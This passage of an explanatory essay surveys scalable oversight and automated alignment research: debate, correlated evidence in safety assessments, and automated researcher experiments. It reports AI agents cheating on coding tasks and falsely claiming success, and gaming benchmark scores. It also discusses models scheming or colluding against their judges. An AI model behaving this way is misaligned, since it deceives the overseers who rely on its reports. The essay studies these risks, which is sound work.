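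None of these experiments tests whether checking only one branch saves work on long tasks, which is debate's main attraction there. To get through four levels of a tree, two AIs have to stay on the same dispute for at least four exchanges. Irving told the podcast 80,000 Hours in 2026 that models' accuracy declines after only a couple of turns, whereas people can argue for hours. Short debates also leave little room for arguments too long for either side to find the error, so good results from them are weak evidence that obfuscation won't appear in longer debates.

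### Yudkowsky and Irving

In August 2026, Irving publicly discussed these problems with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of plans to align superintelligent AI. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), they took turns stating beliefs and showed how much they disagreed by how high they held a hand. Yudkowsky began by saying that aligning a superintelligence is probably beyond current human institutions "or their close neighbors", and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

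Yudkowsky gave several reasons for pessimism in a 2022 essay, and two of them apply directly to debate. One is that people can't check the plans of an AI much more capable than they are, because they can't foresee all the consequences. If so, the judge might not recognise a fault even when the debate arrives at it. The other is that AIs clever enough to predict each other might cooperate against the judge instead of exposing each other's lies. That would undermine the theorems as well as the experiments, since the proofs assume that each AI tries to win.

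In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving said that obfuscated arguments have no good solution yet, that they could affect any method of scalable oversight, and that no method now in use can be shown to work at scale, even in a simplified mathematical model. Irving also thought superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years and already wanted AI development to slow down. Irving worried about training against a weak overseer. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns moves that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A debater trained to convince a weak judge could pick up similar habits.

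Irving disputes that the problem is out of reach. Resolution, the research organisation Irving co-founded, plans to build mathematical models of very capable AIs, prove which oversight methods succeed or fail in them, and then test the promising ones on real systems. Much of this work consists of proofs, which a computer can check, so AI can speed it up. Irving expects that the methods that work may be slower and more expensive than the ones that don't, perhaps by a factor of two to ten, and that companies in a race would be reluctant to pay for them without some government pressure.

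I find Irving's case for the research convincing, because the work on prover-estimator debate turned a vague worry about long arguments into a condition that people can test. But that condition concerns what the two AIs can compute, and a better protocol for narrowing disputes doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about cooperation, which is about what the AIs are trying to do.

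## Judging from many studies whether a new AI is safe

Even AIs that never cooperate against their judges could leave them badly misinformed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis, Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute, examines a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues argue that people could end up confident that a dangerous model is safe, even assuming that the agents don't sabotage the work.

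Under this plan, today's agents help people run experiments on the next model and combine the results into an overall safety assessment. This assessment is an estimate of the probability that the model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its own successor. A wrong assessment could therefore result in a scheming model helping to assess the next one.

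The true label for a safety assessment is how the model behaves once deployed, so a developer can get it only by deploying the model. By then, a scheming model may have caused a catastrophe. A tram line's passenger figures also arrive late, but waiting for them does no harm. Charlie Griffin, who contributed to the paper, calls tasks like safety assessment "unsafe to verify" in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), and describes a trade-off between direct and safe feedback. The most direct feedback comes from letting the full effect happen and measuring it.

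Researchers therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models that they have trained to misbehave.

### Tasks that people misjudge

Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Recognising a bus in a photograph is fuzzy because it is hard to specify what makes something a bus, but people do it reliably. On what the researchers call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, human judgement is systematically flawed, so extra reviewers may only repeat the same mistakes.

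Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, a medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light waves travelled through. They widely accepted it without good evidence, and gave it up only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake, but a developer who deploys a scheming model may not get the chance, so the first assessment has to be right.

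A safety assessment involves at least two tasks of this kind: deciding how much people can infer about the deployed model from a result on a proxy, and combining many such results. Smaller fuzzy decisions also arise in work that looks routine. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour chooses which behaviours to look for, how to set up each scenario, how to interpret what the model did and what to report.

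### Errors that survive review

Training on human approval changes which errors remain. Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers notice 90 of them. Training teaches the agent to avoid those 90, so its work contains far fewer mistakes, but reviewers can't see any that remain. Human researchers want approval too, but training pushes an agent towards it much harder.

Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", letting the model under examination know that it is being tested. Some arguments about very capable AI may be impossible for people to follow, and the volume of AI research will pressure reviewers to read quickly. Once agents also invent the measures of success, a flaw in one measure will affect every study that tries to raise scores on it.

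Current models make errors. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of attempts. These figures are weak evidence for the central claim, because the tasks were extreme and the testers caught the cheating. The paper gives reasons to expect more hidden errors in reviewed AI research than in reviewed human research, but it doesn't measure the errors in either.

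### Ten studies and one assumption

Hidden errors in single studies can make an assessment wrong. An assessment can also be badly wrong when every study is sound and includes an honest estimate of its uncertainty, because the studies may all fail for the same reason.

Suppose ten studies look for signs of scheming in a new model and find none. If the model is in fact scheming, each study has a 20% chance of missing it. If the ten are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is

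0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in ten million. Now suppose all ten rely on one assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that none of them can detect scheming if it is. The chance that all ten miss it is then at least 5%, nearly 500,000 times as high.

Reviewers could judge every study correctly and still not notice the difference, because the 5% can be part of each study's 20%. They would then report the same ten numbers in both cases.

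To turn this into a safety assessment, let s be the probability of scheming before the research and m the chance that every study misses it. If the studies never raise a false alarm, the probability of scheming after the research is

s × m / (s × m + 1 − s)

Starting from an even chance, the results are:

| Studies that found no scheming | Chance that all would miss it | Remaining probability of scheming |
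|---|---|---|
| Ten independent studies | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |
| Ten that share the assumption | 5% | 4.8% |
| A hundred that share the assumption | 5% | 4.8% |
| Ten that share it and one that doesn't | 1% | 1.0% |

Ninety more studies that make the same assumption barely reduce the risk, while a single study that avoids it cuts the risk by almost four fifths. AI agents can easily produce more studies of the same kind, but it is less clear that they can produce one that avoids the assumption, because copies of a model share their weights and training data, and human reviewers share biases too.

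Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all accept the persona selection model, a theory of why AI assistants might behave like people. That shared assumption is easy to spot, but other links between studies are not. Three studies can be linked even when no two of them are. Suppose studies A and B each have an even chance of misleading, independently of each other, and study C misleads whenever A and B both do or neither does. Any two of the three are independent, so a reviewer who checked every pair would put the chance that all three mislead at one in eight, when it is one in four.

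The links can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do so, those studies all fail together. A commenter on an online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* compared this with the financial models that banks used to price bundles of loans before 2008. Analysts had used data from years when house prices only rose to estimate how likely the loans were to default together, and those estimates no longer held when prices fell.

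### Two objections to splitting

A natural response is to split the assessment into smaller questions. Bowkis and colleagues raise two objections.

One problem is that some parts still require contested judgement. A typical part would be to judge how relevant an experiment on a small, deliberately misaligned model is to whether the new model is scheming. Experts will disagree about this, and misjudging it could invalidate any assessment that relies on the experiment. Iterated amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate all rely on a person being able to judge each part correctly.

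Bowkis and colleagues concede that splitting is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, and they leave open how often this is true in alignment research. Most parts probably are easier to judge, such as whether an experiment's code did what the paper describes. But the conclusion may depend mainly on the few that aren't.

They also object that existing methods can't combine the results from the parts. Each part yields a probability, and the combined probability depends on how the parts are correlated. Debate usually avoids this problem by treating an argument as a chain of deductions. Prover-estimator debate goes further by requiring one AI to say how the subclaims depend on one another, but two AIs with the same training may overlook the same assumption.

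How serious this objection is depends on how reviewers split the evidence. If they split it only into the ten studies, they overlook the shared assumption. If they treat the assumption as a separate question, they can estimate that it is 95% likely to be true, judge the studies as if it were true, and combine the two to get the right figure of about 5%. Safety engineers already use diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to show which pieces of evidence depend on which. Treating assumptions separately works only when somebody has noticed them, and in the bus report no one asked about the lease.

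Basing the assessment on a few key studies would leave fewer correlations to work out. But an agent would probably have to choose those studies from thousands, and people would then have to trust its choice.

### Proposed remedies and tests

Instead of splitting the task, developers could again try training an agent on easier ones. For example, the agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then design a new experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. Bowkis and colleagues object that the agent will learn to predict the wrong thing if the existing tests don't measure honesty reliably, and that nobody can check its new experiments directly.

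To find out which methods work, researchers need hard-to-judge tasks with known answers. The paper suggests two sources. Experts can mark work that non-experts find hard to judge, as in sandwiching. Researchers can also use projects that finished after a model's training data ends, much as developers train forecasters on past events. With such tasks, they could run several experiments:

- Agents forecast groups of related events, which tests directly whether they can combine correlated evidence.
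- One team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team tries to find them with help from agents.
- Non-experts use different methods of oversight to combine correlated evidence, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'.

A more unusual proposal is to have an agent regularly carry out a few new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent would see only the new studies and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the first agent would be scored on how well the second did. People would have much less to check. But if the original papers share a false assumption, the first agent could score well with studies that lead to the same false conclusions, so someone would still have to test the conclusions in another way.

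Another remedy is the mathematical work Irving now does at Resolution. Its launch post, *Resolution (fka Sequent)* (2026), argues that theory gives people a better filter for automated research, because "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". But people must still decide whether a proof's assumptions hold for a real AI. If every proof relies on the same false assumption, their conclusions could all be wrong.

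### The hopeful replies

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, accepts much of the diagnosis. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike writes that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. But Leike doubts that automated alignment research has to wait until this problem is solved, because researchers can already measure progress in several areas. They could write detailed marking criteria for other areas and improve the criteria whenever an agent exploits them. If agents lack judgement about which ideas are promising, they can try many ideas and repeat the best experiments several times.

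Leike also sets a more modest goal than aligning a superintelligence. People need only build an AI that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to do it. They should be able to understand its work because it is in their own field. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025) makes the related point that much empirical alignment research resembles ordinary science, which people have a good record of evaluating.

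Repeating an experiment protects against chance results but does little to expose a mistaken assumption that every repetition shares. One reader of Leike's essay objected that science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by one model, or a few related ones, would lose this protection. The same reader doubted that people could isolate and check the fuzzy decisions, because an agent makes dozens of them while writing a single program.

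Two experiments show what agents can do when a score is available. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine Claude agents the problem of training a strong model with only the flawed labels of a weaker one. They measured success by

(trained model's score − weak model's score) / (score with true labels − weak model's score)

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming problems, but another of their methods failed on programming. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on a production model, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. The agents also found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem, none of which the researchers had predicted.

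In the other experiment, Chen, Wen and Kirchner reply directly to Bowkis and colleagues. For *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they had Claude agents train small models to correct ten faults, including deception and agreeing with users' false beliefs. In this setup, they write, "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides whether a fix works". For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. On the seven faults for which experienced researchers submitted ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human idea. That comparison favours the agents, who could try about 150 methods per fault, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

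Someone still has to decide whether the benchmarks measure what matters. The agents, the monitor that looked for cheating and the AI that audited the trained models were all versions of Claude, so these checks may miss the same problems. Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge that their results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise.

Their data also gives a small example of why evidence is hard to combine. After training, scores on a test of following instructions fell for all ten faults, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for five of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, so every method passed. If each score had been equally likely to rise or fall, all ten would fall by chance once in 1,024 times. But all ten runs used the same 200 test prompts, and some started from the same model, so the results aren't independent and the true probability is hard to calculate.

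Another reply is that people will know AI research is unreliable and give it less weight. A commenter on the summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected this to harm productivity more than safety, with millions of AI-written papers moving opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. People may plausibly react this way, but distrusting each study more does not correct for a shared assumption. In the earlier example, doubling each study's chance of misleading to 40% gives 0.4¹⁰, or about one in 10,000, still far below 5%. To reach 5% this way, reviewers would have to assume a 74% chance that each study misleads.

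A second commenter, who tests AI systems that operate in the physical world, thought less of the problem was fuzzy than the paper suggests. Engineers can list the situations that matter and measure how many the tests have covered. This replaces part of the judgement with a count, though the commenter agreed that it doesn't help with correlated evidence.

### Asking experts only what they can rule out

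Some verdicts are difficult because no single person knows enough. A cardiologist may not know what is wrong with a patient but can often say that it isn't heart disease. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, use answers like this to measure an AI's accuracy on multiple-choice questions that no single expert could answer:

1. Take a question with K possible answers, each in a different expert's field.
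2. Pick one expert at random and ask whether the answer lies in that expert's field.
3. A "yes" gives the correct answer. A "no" rules out one option.
4. After each "no", check whether the AI had chosen the option that the expert ruled out.

An AI with the right answer never chooses the option that the expert ruled out. An AI with a wrong answer chooses it with a probability of 1/(K − 1). If q is the share of these questions on which the AI avoided the ruled-out option, its accuracy is estimated by

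(K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four options and a q of 90%, the estimate is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

A "no" carries less information than a correct answer. To get an estimate as precise as one from n correct answers, researchers need

n × (1 + (K − 2) / A)

of them, where A is the AI's accuracy. For four options and an accuracy of 70%, this is about four times as many. For 16 options and an accuracy of 20%, it is 71 times as many.

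For four question sets, Yin and colleagues compared estimates from small samples with the AI's score on all the questions. They tested one of the sets with two ways of prompting the AI. The last column gives the typical random variation on a set with ten options per question.

| Labels used | Average error over the five comparisons | Random variation, ten options |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 1.9 points | 2.4 points |
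| The same number of ruled-out options | 1.8 points | 8.0 points |
| Enough ruled-out options to match the precision of correct answers | 2.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Correct answers and ruled-out options, weighted by precision | 1.4 points | 1.8 points |

The combination did best, partly because it used more labels. Ruled-out options were much less useful on a small set of Japanese company reports that the AI had to sort into 16 industries. The AI's estimated accuracy was 10.8% using ruled-out options, with a random variation of 16.5 points, and 19.4% using correct answers.

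The researchers also used these labels to train two programs that automatically design AI agents. The resulting agents outperformed hand-designed ones on science questions, mathematics and medical abstracts. For each program, they tried both q and the corrected estimate as the score and reported whichever worked better, which somewhat overstates the results.

The researchers simulated all the expert answers, using questions whose correct answers they already knew, so every "no" was right. Real experts will make mistakes. If they wrongly reject the correct option 5% of the time, a perfect AI would score about 95%, and collecting more labels would not correct the error.

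The method deals with the limits of one person's expertise, but it doesn't solve either problem that Bowkis and colleagues describe. It needs a complete list of options, exactly one of which is right. Even if specialists in deception, sabotage and cyberattacks each report no fault in a new model, it could still fail in a way that none of them studies. The specialists could also all be wrong for the same reason, for example if they all assume that the model can't tell when it is being tested. Their answers are more useful for stopping a release than for approving one, because a serious fault found by any one of them rules out the option "safe".
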